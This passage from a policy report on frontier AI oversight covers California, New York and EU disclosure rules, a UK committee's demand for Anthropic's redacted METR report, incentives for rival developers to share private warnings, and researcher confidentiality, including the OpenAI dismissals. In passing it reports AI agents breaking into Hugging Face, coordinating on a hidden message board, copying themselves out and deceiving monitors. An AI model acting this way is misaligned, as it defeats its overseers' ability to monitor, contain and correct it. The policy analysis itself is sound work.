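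Both criticisms seem right about the summaries. The company designs the assessment and writes the summary that the state gets, and a summary could truthfully include a phrase like "not yet by a factor of 2". The law bans materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it exempts good-faith statements that were reasonable at the time. An official who sees only the summary would have trouble telling whether to ask for more.

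California can demand more through an ordinary investigation. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened one into OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack, then subpoenaed the company for details about the security of its models (Duball, 2026, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*). The state sued OpenAI in November and called the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). The duty to keep unredacted documents for five years means an investigator can still obtain the redacted passages long after publication.

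But a subpoena works best after something has visibly gone wrong. The victim of the Hugging Face attack told the public about it. If a model had secretly sabotaged research inside a company, the attorney general would have needed some other reason to investigate.

### New York follows in January

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would amend it to resemble California's law, which they did in 2026. Its rules on redaction and internal use largely follow California's, but developers will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. A new office in the state's financial regulator, the Department of Financial Services, will oversee developers. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million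 for later ones.

Three days is enough time to report an incident but often too little to explain it. OpenAI took four days after Hugging Face's announcement just to identify its own agents as the attackers. The shorter deadline therefore makes sense if officials treat the first report as provisional.

AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that Illinois has enacted a similar law. A developer may soon have to send related confidential reports to several states, each of which could leak them. A single federal recipient would reduce that risk, and SB 53 lets California accept compliance with an equivalent federal standard on incidents. But according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, the federal government has actively opposed state regulation of frontier AI without adopting a comparable law.

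### The European Union

The EU gives its regulator much more information than California does, but mainly about models that companies sell. Under the AI Act, the developer of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, including how it trained and tested the model, and give it to the European Commission's AI Office on request. Developers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce "systemic" risks and report serious incidents. These duties have applied since August 2, 2025, although developers have until August 2027 to comply for models already on sale by then. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026.

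A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, describes how developers can comply. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Before selling a model covered by that chapter, a signatory gives the AI Office a report on the model's risks and safeguards. The AI Office's copy must be unredacted unless national security law requires redactions.

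The public may get only a summary, and only if publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. The developer can remove anything from that summary that would weaken its safeguards or reveal "sensitive commercial information". This standard is looser than California's "trade secrets", since many facts are commercially sensitive without being legally protected secrets. But Europe's regulator can read the removed material without opening an investigation, so excessive redaction does less harm there.

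The code's deadlines for reporting incidents depend on what happened. A developer has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to people's health, their rights, property or the environment. The five-day deadline also applies if a model copies itself out of a company, even if nobody is hurt, though California might not require a report of the same event.

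Article 78 of the AI Act requires officials to protect trade secrets, including source code, and to request only data that is strictly necessary for their work. They must also secure the data and delete it when they no longer need it. They may share confidential information with regulators in countries outside the EU that have agreed to protect it. Members of the public can request documents from EU institutions under a separate law. The Commission can refuse to protect commercial interests, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. California's exemption for the reports it receives has no public-interest exception.

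European law is weakest on models used only inside the company that developed them. The Act's duties mostly begin when a developer places a model on the market, and research and testing before that point are largely exempt. Its preamble says the duties should not apply to a model used for "purely internal processes that are not essential for providing a product" or service to others, as long as it doesn't affect people's rights. A company could argue that a model like Model 2 fits this description. A regulator might answer that a model that writes code and training data for the company's next product is essential to that product. Which reading prevails determines whether the Act covers the most capable systems.

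| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force in December 2026? | Yes | No, from January 1, 2027 | Yes |
| Usual deadline for incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, under the code |
| Covers a model used only internally? | Yes, mostly through confidential summaries | Largely as in California | Mostly not, unless the model is essential to a product or service |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

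For a company with annual revenue of $46 billion, four times Anthropic's reported revenue for the second quarter of 2026, the maximum European penalty would be about $1.4 billion. A large penalty gives companies a strong reason to answer regulators when the law clearly covers their models, but it is of little use against a company that can argue its model isn't covered.

### Parliament asks for the missing evidence

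Britain has no comparable law, so its legislators had to ask for the information. On November 27, 2026, Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, wrote to Anthropic about METR's November assessment. He asked for the unredacted report or some other access to the missing material, and for the basis of each redaction (Faisal, 2026, *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report*). The committee had questioned staff from Anthropic and three other developers in October for an inquiry that is still taking evidence.

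Anthropic refused on December 4, the day of the deadline. White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, replied in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* that the missing information was "highly commercially sensitive" and could accelerate other AI developers. She gave this reason for the redactions as a whole and didn't explain each one. She also accepted that withholding the material "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work", and called this a trade-off that Anthropic continued to assess.

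Byrne (2026) replied the same day, in a letter with the same title, and asked for a copy "on a confidential basis" by December 11. He accepted that there was a case for not publishing the material but argued that Anthropic could still show it privately to a committee with a duty to scrutinize AI developers. He also wrote that Anthropic's reasoning strengthened concerns that AI companies were putting competition ahead of public safety. As of December 5, Anthropic had not publicly replied.

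Byrne's second request is harder to refuse than his first. White objected that the information could help competitors, but a confidential copy would reach them only if somebody leaked or misused it. If Anthropic refuses again, it will need to argue that the committee can't keep the information confidential or that its members don't need it.

White had also told Byrne that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions. Even so, legislators may want to know whether the acceleration will continue, and METR couldn't publish the forecasts and details of bottlenecks that would help answer that. White's letter also mentions that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed a legal speed limit on recursive self-improvement. A government could enforce such a limit only if it could measure how fast a company's research was going, which would require evidence much like what Anthropic withheld.

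### What a legislature can compel, and keep secret

Commons committees have a formal power to send for "persons, papers and records", and they have occasionally used it effectively. In November 2018 another committee used it to obtain internal Facebook documents that a California court had sealed. The documents came from the founder of a small American software company who was visiting London, and the committee published about 250 pages the next month.

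The case shows that a committee can force somebody within its reach to hand over documents. It also gives companies reason to worry about what happens to their secrets afterwards, because parliamentary privilege protects the committee from being sued for publishing them. Byrne is offering to keep the material confidential, which the earlier committee never did for Facebook, but Anthropic would be relying on his committee's word.

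The power is also weak against somebody who refuses. The committee could summon Anthropic's staff in Britain, but the company and its records are mostly in the United States. The committee could ask the House to find a refusal in contempt, but the House has not fined anybody since 1666. When the political adviser Dominic Cummings refused to give evidence to the committee that had obtained the Facebook papers, the House only formally admonished him. Bad publicity is probably a stronger incentive for a newly listed company to comply.

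Each additional reader also makes a leak more likely. To illustrate with invented numbers, if each reader had a 1% chance of leaking a document, the chance of a leak would be about 6% with six evaluators and about 14% with eleven committee members and four staff. The committee could reduce the risk by reading the report in a guarded room without taking copies, which would also make it harder for a leaker to prove their claims.

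Legislators may not be able to judge much of the redacted evidence. A graph of an intermediate training measure would mean little to most of them, while an estimated range for next year's progress would be useful immediately. Anthropic could give the committee the forecasts and bottlenecks in confidence, and let technical experts at a government institute check the rest and report whether METR's conclusions follow from the evidence. That would protect the most useful technical secrets better than handing over the whole report, and would still give the committee more to rely on than Anthropic's assurance.

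People who handle secrets also change jobs. In September, Matt Clifford, who chairs a state research funding agency, was taking a senior role at Anthropic. Onwurah, who chairs another Commons committee, asked the government that month what would stop commercially valuable information from spreading through him. Three people who worked on *Trust but Verify* have since joined California's Office of Emergency Services, Anthropic and OpenAI respectively. Governments need people who understand AI companies, so they can't avoid such moves entirely, but it is reasonable for rival companies to care who reads their reports.

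### Access by invitation

Britain's main source of inside knowledge is its AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models before release. Companies give it access voluntarily. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that Anthropic declined to submit its latest model in September 2026, raising fears in Britain that only the US government would get to review frontier AI. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) identifies the model as Claude Mythos 5.1. The story came from people who spoke to the Financial Times, not from an announcement by either side.

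The British government would probably not announce that it had early access to an unreleased model. In January an MP asked whether AISI had received early access to the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta, as it had to Google's Gemini 3. The minister replied that the government does not give "a running commentary on models being tested", according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). If the government answers this way every time, nobody can infer anything about unreleased models from its answer. But the public also can't find out when a company refuses access, so it can't tell whether voluntary access is working.

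On December 3 the minister Chris Elmore answered a question about Anthropic's decision to pause the release of its next model. He wrote, in UK Parliament's *USA: Anthropic* (2026), that AISI "continues to test the world's most capable models prior to their deployment" and has strong relationships with developers, including Anthropic. His reply is compatible with the report from September, since AISI can test many of the most capable models without testing all of them. It also refers to testing before deployment, which may leave out models that a company intends to keep to itself. The government could publish how many requests for access it made each year and how many companies refused, without naming any model.

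Making access compulsory would prevent companies from refusing it. Narayan (2026), Britain's minister for AI, told Byrne in September that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". But a company that is forced to give access may volunteer less to inspectors. AISI has benefited from developers who wanted it to find weaknesses, so a law would work best as a fallback for companies that stop cooperating.

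### What government institutes should tell each other

A finding about an American model may matter to many countries, most of which have no access to it. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, proposes a way for the British and American institutes to decide what to pass on to their counterparts elsewhere. She asks whether the information is proprietary, and whether a leak could help somebody build more capable models or endanger national security. The answers sort it into tiers:

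| Tier | Examples | Default |
|---|---|---|
| "No Brainers" | Testing standards, testing software, definitions of an incident | Share |
| "Gray Area" | Results of tests on a model that is now public, detailed testing methods, forecasts of capabilities | Decide case by case |
| "High Trust" | Results for a model before its release, access to the model, training secrets, reports of cyber incidents at developers | Don't share with the whole network, though perhaps with a close ally |

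Thurnherr's tiers reflect the same difficulty that companies face with their own warnings. She notes that a leaked test result could direct rivals toward research they hadn't considered promising, and that safety work also tends to make AI more reliable and therefore more useful. She also expects companies to withhold information from an institute that shares too much, unless the law requires them to provide it.

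In Thurnherr's scheme, a test result stays in the most restricted tier until the model is released, then moves to the middle one. If the company never releases the model, the result never moves, and other countries might never hear about the model's most worrying behavior. Thurnherr wrote when public release was the natural time to share results more widely. For internal models, an institute could instead use a fixed date, or share a result once a public model reaches similar capabilities.

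Cyber incidents don't fit neatly into the restricted tier. A detailed report could show thieves how to break into a developer, which is the danger Thurnherr has in mind. But if a developer's agents are breaking into other people's systems, the next victim could be in any country, and that country's government needs to know what to look for. Thurnherr allows for sharing less detailed versions, which in this case would still contain most of what a defender needs: what the agents attacked, how, and whether the attack has stopped.

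She presents the scheme as provisional, and many of her ratings for risks and benefits are "unclear". Her categories are also broad. Test results, for example, include both a finding that a model failed a dangerous task and an account of how it succeeded, though the first may be much less sensitive.

### Auditors for the White House

The US federal government has tried voluntary commitments. On September 29, 2026, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump, whose administration uses "super intelligence" to mean all AI. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 3) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

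The companies will therefore choose their auditors a month before the standards are due. This is workable, since an auditor can spend its first weeks learning how a company works. But a company that wanted an easy audit could pick a firm with little AI experience and let it help interpret the new standards.

An auditor could provide the regular checking that SB 53 lacks by reading the full risk assessments and comparing them with the summaries that the company sends to California. To help the government, though, it would need permission to report its findings to officials even if the company objects, and a company could withdraw from the accord because it is voluntary. Financial auditors have a similar problem because the companies they check also pay them, but the law gives them duties to investors and regulators that a client can't waive. AI auditors would need similar duties before officials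 could rely on them.

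## Can rival developers warn one another in private?

A report to a government may never reach the rival developers who most need it. With an early warning, those developers could search their own logs for the same behavior and change a training run before it finishes. It isn't publicly known whether OpenAI privately warned Anthropic and Google when it first noticed its agents' message board in late May 2026, but with a warning they could have checked whether their own agents were doing the same.

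But OpenAI's closest competitors would also have learned from the warning that its agents could organize themselves in large groups. This helps explain why, in Cotra's view, developers learn mainly from what their rivals publish.

### What each side gains and loses

Suppose developers A and B have each discovered a failure that the other hasn't met yet. A warning is worth 4 points to the company that receives it, which avoids an accident. The sender gains 1 point, because an accident at a rival would bring suspicion and new rules to the whole industry, but it gives up 3 points of its lead. Sending a warning therefore costs 2 points overall. The numbers are invented, and A's result comes first:

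| | B shares | B stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| A shares | 2, 2 | −2, 4 |
| A stays silent | 4, −2 | 0, 0 |

A ends up 2 points better off by staying silent, whatever B does, and so does B, whatever A does. Both therefore stay silent and get nothing, although each would have gained 2 points if both had shared. This is a prisoner's dilemma.

The dilemma disappears if a rival's accident would hurt the sender badly enough. If the sender would lose 5 points from the accident instead of 1, it would gain 2 points overall by sending a warning, even if the rival never sent one in return. Developers should therefore be most willing to warn each other about failures that could end in catastrophe, since every company would suffer the consequences. But they have to believe in the danger first, and the most alarming failures often reveal the most about a model, so the sender may also lose more of its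 lead by sharing them.

Two companies that expect to keep finding problems can also do better than the table suggests. Suppose each shares in every round until it catches the other withholding a finding, and then stops for good. A company that withholds and is caught gets 4 points once and nothing afterwards, while one that keeps sharing gets 2 points a round. If p is the probability that another round follows each one, continued sharing is worth 2 ÷ (1 − p) points on average, which at least matches the 4 points from withholding if p is at least 50%.

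In practice A can't easily catch B, because B's silence may only mean that B has found nothing. If A discovers a withheld finding with probability q, sharing is stable only if

p ≥ 1 ÷ (1 + q)

If A discovers one in four withheld findings, the probability of another round has to be at least 80%. Fast progress makes this condition harder to meet, because a developer that expects to be far ahead of its rivals within a year has little reason to protect its reputation for candor among them.

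The leader also gains less from the exchange. If A has a useful warning in every round and B has one in only half of them, A loses 2 points per round by sharing its warnings and receives an average of 2 from B's, so it gains nothing overall.

A trusted intermediary could reduce the sender's loss by removing technical details from a warning and passing on the rest without naming the sender. If the loss fell from 3 points to half a point, sending would be worthwhile whatever the rival did. Removing the name helps less in a small group, where the others can often guess it. The intermediary could also inspect both companies' incident records, which would make withholding easier to catch.

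METR has seen inside several companies, but it couldn't easily pass warnings between them. Under its confidentiality rules, staff who saw the same failure at two companies couldn't simply tell either about the other.

### The Frontier Model Forum

The existing organization closest to such an intermediary is the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit association that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The Forum still had these six members in June 2026, when its executive director testified to Congress (Meserole, 2026). They do not include Elon Musk's xAI or any Chinese developer.

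In March 2025 all six signed a voluntary agreement to warn each other about certain risks. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists what it covers:

- vulnerabilities in models, such as jailbreaks and poisoned training data
- threats from people trying to gain access to models or manipulate them
- "capabilities of concern" that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons, hacking and model autonomy

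A report that an internal model had broken out of its test environment seems to fit the last category. The agreement therefore allows the kind of warning that is hardest to give in public, though it doesn't appear to require one.

Members of the Frontier Model Forum may use the information they receive only for safety and security. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses, including better safeguards, evaluations, monitoring and safety research. A company can follow this rule fairly easily with a file of jailbreaks, which it can keep on the safety team's computers. The rule is harder to follow with ideas, because a research director who learns that a rival's model can hide its reasoning won't forget it when planning the next training run.

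The public knows little about how members have used the agreement. In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. In May the Forum said the exchange had led to "concrete safety and security improvements", but it named none and didn't say how many warnings members had sent. The full text of the agreement is not public. A commenter in *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem* cited this as an obstacle, because outsiders can't tell how anyone would enforce the agreement, "if at all".

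*Frontier Model Forum*, a blog post citing Bloomberg, reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI began using the Forum in April 2026 to share methods of detecting "distillation attacks", in which somebody queries a model on a huge scale to train a copy. Like the jailbreaks, these attacks come from outsiders who threaten every member, so a company that describes one gives up very little of its lead. The known examples are therefore weak evidence that a member would tell its rivals about dangerous behavior in its own internal model. The Forum says members have shared information in all three categories, but it hasn't given an example of a warning about a capability.

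The Forum also argues that taking part in an exchange shouldn't trigger a duty to report to regulators, because companies would share less if it did. That is reasonable for near misses, which the law might not require anyone to report. But it would be bad if five competitors knew about a serious incident and the authorities didn't.

### What companies had promised

Companies had promised the White House in 2023 that they would share information about risks with each other and with governments. To find out whether they did, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and applied them to the 16 companies that had signed. Two researchers scored each company on each indicator, using only what the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on about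 three quarters of the 480 scores and settled the rest with their colleagues. Four of the indicators concerned information sharing:

| Indicator | Companies that met it |
|---|---|
| Shares information with other companies | 9 of 16 (56.3%) |
| Shares information with governments | 2 of 16 (12.5%) |
| Belongs to a forum for sharing information | 16 of 16 (100%) |
| The forum shares information about risks | 7 of 16 (43.8%) |

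Every company earned the perfect score by joining a consortium run by the US government's AI Safety Institute, but Wang and colleagues found no clear sign that members used the consortium to exchange information about risks. Most of the seven companies that met the last indicator did so through the Frontier Model Forum, whose members didn't sign their agreement until three months after the study's cut-off date. The Forum had by then arranged some briefings about members' published findings, but the score is better evidence that companies joined these groups than that they warned one another.

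The low scores are also hard to interpret, because a company that regularly warned its rivals in secret would have scored zero. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that companies may not be free to disclose what they share. An exchange could solve this problem by publishing how many warnings its members sent each year, without revealing any findings.

Companies' own frameworks for managing catastrophic risks promise even less. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve of them against 65 criteria drawn partly from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and Anthropic's was the highest at 34%. Most of the companies used phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important actions, including pauses in development. Similarly, under its February 2025 framework, Google DeepMind "may also consider"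 disclosing information to outside organizations. A company can keep such a commitment by considering a warning and deciding not to send it.

Stelling and colleagues also found that several companies measure their models' risk relative to competitors' models, and worried that this could lower standards across the industry. Private exchange could make that worse, because a developer that learns its rivals are running a dangerous model without extra safeguards may decide that it can take the same risk, though it may instead fix its own model.

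### Competition law and confidentiality

Antitrust law also limits what rival developers can tell each other. In the United States, it forbids agreements between rivals that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn price-fixing outright, but they judge most exchanges of information under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. Sharing a list of jailbreaks restrains competition very little. A warning that includes an unreleased model's test scores and launch date is riskier, because a rival can use them to judge how hard it has to compete. An agreement that both companies will delay their next models is riskier still.

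Duties of confidentiality also limit what companies can share. An incident log may contain a customer's data or describe a flaw that another company hasn't fixed. A company can also lose legal protection for a trade secret if it doesn't take reasonable steps to keep it secret, so it needs a contract before sending one to a competitor. The Forum spent about a year working with its members' experts and lawyers on the scope and legal protections of its agreement. Companies can't do that during an emergency, which is a good reason to have an agreement ready.

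Developers have little official guidance. The US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 and were working on new ones in July 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). In the meantime, companies can describe a plan to either agency and ask whether the agency would object. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing routes give developers more room for joint safety work than the public debate suggests.

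Cybersecurity has had clearer rules for longer. The 2015 law on sharing information about cyber threats shields companies from antitrust liability, although ArcaMax reports that political objections have held up a long-term renewal. The law might protect a company that describes an attack on its model, but it is less clear whether it would protect one that describes how its model deceived the company's staff.

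A U.S. Senate bill introduced in July 2026, the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, would fill that gap by exempting exchanges of information about serious AI risks from antitrust law. Those risks include AI that substantially reduces its developer's ability to monitor, contain or shut it down, and many of the most worrying findings about internal models fit that description. Companies that receive a warning would have to use it for security and have reasonable internal controls against other uses. The bill wouldn't protect exchanges of price or cost information.

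A company that relied on the exemption in court would have to prove that it had acted in good faith and that security was its "exclusive purpose", with only insubstantial exceptions. Warnings about an escaped model should pass that test fairly easily. Warnings about distillation attacks, which the Office of Senator Adam Schiff's *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026) lists first, might have more difficulty, because preventing copying also protects a company's profits. AIP's legislative tracker, *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026* (2026), lists only the bill's introduction. Gold's *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (2026) reports that senators had also tried to add a narrow exemption to the annual defense bill.

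Warnings may be the least controversial part of the bill, which would also let companies agree to delay or limit their models if they first notified the Justice Department. The notice would be exempt from public-records requests, so the public might not find out why two models were late. In September a lawsuit accused Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of having already made an illegal agreement to slow down (Scripps News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both more regulation and an antitrust exemption (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). Hanley and Rao called the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026).

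The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked a panel of antitrust experts about agreements to slow AI development. Most opposed an antitrust exemption, though many wanted guidance from the agencies. One cited a 1978 case in which the Supreme Court rejected building safety as a defense for the National Society of Professional Engineers' ban on competitive bidding. Companies that restrict competition therefore can't count on a safety defense. The panel wasn't asked about warnings alone, but experts who think existing law can handle a joint slowdown would presumably be more willing to allow a warning.

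Congress could pass the protection for warnings first and consider agreements to delay models separately. A company that receives a warning can then decide for itself whether to delay its model, without any agreement.

### Borrowing from cybersecurity

People who handle computer attacks have a simple way to say how far a warning may travel. The sender marks it with a label from the Traffic Light Protocol, which an international association of incident-response teams called FIRST maintains:

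| Label | Who may see the information |
|---|---|
| TLP:RED | Only the individuals who receive it |
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organization who need to know |
| TLP:AMBER | Those people, and the organization's clients who need to know |
| TLP:GREEN | The wider security community, but not the public |
| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone |

A recipient has to ask the sender before passing the information further. The labels aren't legally binding by themselves, but they work because a team that ignores them will stop receiving warnings. This is the repeated game from the constructed example, with the advantage that a sender is more likely to notice a leaked warning than one that another team never sent.

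AI developers could divide a single finding into parts and share them under different labels. In the case of the message boards, OpenAI might have given one safety lead at each company a RED briefing on the training run that seemed to encourage the behavior. It could have sent an AMBER+STRICT note describing what to look for in the logs, then released a CLEAR version once the other companies had checked. The note would have provided most of the protection without needing to mention training.

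Developers would need to add a label that limits a warning to safety and security staff, along with rules on use like the Forum's. AMBER+STRICT keeps information inside an organization, but at an AI company that includes the people building the next model. A bank that learns how thieves attacked another bank can use the information only to defend itself, whereas an AI developer may be able to use a warning to catch up with a rival. Even the new label and rules would work poorly at a company where the same researchers work on safety and build the models.

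### New arrangements in 2026

On September 15, 2026, OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google to create a standards body (The Straits Times, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*). The companies are modeling it on FINRA, a private organization that regulates American brokers. The body's reported name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, and the companies first wanted it to have federal oversight (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). They now hope to launch it without that oversight by early 2027, according to people familiar with the plan who spoke to The Information (*Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*). FINRA answers to a federal regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission, so the new body would lack an important part of the FINRA model.

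A standards body could make private warnings more reliable if it required members to send them and punished those that didn't. In the constructed example, a company gains 2 points by staying silent, so a penalty of just over 2 points would be enough if the body caught every offender. If it caught one in four, the penalty would have to exceed 8 points. A body that relied on its members' goodwill might struggle to impose a penalty that large on one of its three founders.

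Developers can also test each other's models. In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their own safety tests on several of each other's public models and published the results. This revealed few secrets, since each company could already buy access to the other's public models. Testing internal models would let a rival measure their capabilities directly.

Exchanging tests would reveal much less than exchanging results. A developer whose internal model had deceived its monitors could send rivals the test that exposed the deception, and they could run it on their own internal models without reporting the results to anyone. The rivals would learn that the sender had thought the test worth building, but not how its model had scored.

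## What may an individual researcher say?

A company decides whether to warn its rivals about a problem in an internal model, but one of its researchers usually sees the problem first. If she thinks the company is doing too little about it, she may want to tell someone outside. Much of what she knows is confidential, and she could lose her job or face a lawsuit for sharing it.

Some warnings reveal little about a system's capabilities. In 2022 Microsoft tested the unreleased GPT-4 in Bing in India before OpenAI's safety board had approved it. Two members of Congress, Warren and Trahan, described the episode in a letter to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Microsoft at first denied the test, then confirmed it after a former OpenAI employee reported it. Outsiders learned that somebody had skipped a safety check, but almost nothing about GPT-4's abilities. A researcher who has watched a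 model deceive its monitors would find it harder to report the problem without revealing what the model can do.

### What a researcher has promised

AI companies normally require staff to sign a confidentiality agreement, a contract not to share what they learn at work. It can cover almost anything that isn't public, and it usually still applies after they leave. Even without a contract, trade-secret law protects information that is valuable because competitors don't have it, if the company takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. A training method would normally qualify. The mere fact that a model lied to a tester might not, though the contract could still cover it.

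Since 2016, American law has let people give a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, if they do so solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of the law. This exception doesn't cover telling a journalist or an outside evaluator. It also offers little help to someone whose employer is doing something dangerous but legal.

A non-disparagement agreement forbids criticism even if the critic reveals no secrets. OpenAI told some departing employees they had to sign one to keep equity they had already earned. After this became public in May 2024, the company wrote to former employees that it had not canceled anyone's vested equity and would not enforce the agreements.

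Researchers usually need the company's permission to publish a paper, too. Its reviewers can remove a training secret, but they can also hold back a result that makes the company look bad, and outsiders won't know the paper exists. One researcher quit OpenAI over this, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*. OpenAI denied suppressing research and said it had expanded its work on economics, the field in dispute.

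### Telling the company first

Raising a concern inside the company reveals nothing to rivals. OpenAI has had a telephone line for anonymous reports since 2024, and its policy forbids retaliation and recognizes employees' right to go to government agencies. It expanded the policy in January 2026. In *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), the whistleblower group AIWI called the expanded policy the most comprehensive among frontier AI companies.

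But a procedure designed for misconduct may not suit a safety problem. The earlier version of OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2024) referred objections to research plans, product launches and the company's general direction to the teams responsible for those matters, rather than treating them as misconduct. A researcher who thought a launch was unsafe could therefore have ended up complaining to the people planning it. The policy also asked staff not to conduct their own investigations. That makes sense for suspected fraud, but it is awkward for a safety researcher, whose job is to investigate models.

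The company can also ignore a warning. Months before the Hugging Face break-in, two employees emailed top executives that OpenAI wasn't doing enough about security, according to The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026). The executives replied that testing had to move as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. The employees had used the channel companies prefer and disclosed nothing to outsiders, but their warning didn't prevent the incident.

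### The dismissals at OpenAI

On October 1, 2026, news broke that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". OpenAI also described a pattern of misconduct, but it has not publicly identified the information or said what each researcher did with it.

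A week later, Korbak, Wang and Balesni sent OpenAI's safety oversight bodies a letter titled *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. In it, they denied that they had gone beyond their jobs in dealing with outsiders. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR during its investigation of the Hugging Face incident, and Balesni had also worked on OpenAI's side of the investigation. Wang had helped lead the company's work on safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments that a system is safe.

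The more specific accusations against individuals come mostly from the researchers' own accounts, which they gave in the letter and on social media. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, collected several of them:

| Researcher | Reason for the dismissal, according to the researcher | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR; OpenAI told him this orally, not in writing | Talking to METR was his job, and he tried to follow policies that the company was still developing |
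| Wang | Access to an executive's email | OpenAI gave her the access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked; she opened a sensitive email by accident and reported it within minutes |
| Balesni | Talking too much to outside safety organizations | Senior people knew about his work with other companies, he kept his managers informed, and he removed sensitive details before sharing documents |

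OpenAI's investigation reportedly began with a leak. On September 1, The Information reported that the design of OpenAI's Astra model improved performance but made the model's reasoning harder for people to see. The three researchers deny being the source and say they had no reason to leak the story, because it undermined their efforts to get several companies to agree on limits to such designs.

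OpenAI fired three safety researchers it suspected of passing details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), which relays Wall Street Journal reporting. Security staff called the three into meetings in September, asked them to unlock their personal phones, and then asked to see their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Some of them had set messages to Greenblatt to disappear. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026) reports that OpenAI considered Signal an unapproved channel but told the Wall Street Journal that using it wasn't the only reason for the dismissals.

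OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), in force since January, lists "using non-approved communication channels" as an example of misconduct. OpenAI had some grounds for concern. A company that expects lawsuits has to keep relevant records, which it can't do if messages delete themselves. OpenAI was also worried about spying, since police had recently arrested one of its engineers for allegedly bugging a room where executives met.

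Greenblatt co-wrote the outside investigation into the Hugging Face incident with two other people, so some contact with him was part of the work that OpenAI had authorized. Public accounts don't show whether the Signal chats were about that investigation, Astra's design or something else. Disappearing messages also have an innocent purpose, because nobody can steal them later. If no copies survive, neither side may be able to prove what the chats contained.

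The two sides may therefore disagree less about what happened than about whether it was allowed. The researchers deny leaking to The Information and breaking the rules, but they don't deny discussing sensitive matters with outsiders. OpenAI calls its policies "clear", while the researchers say the company was writing its policies for the investigation as it went along. Both could be right if the general rule was clear but nobody had decided how it applied to an unprecedented investigation.

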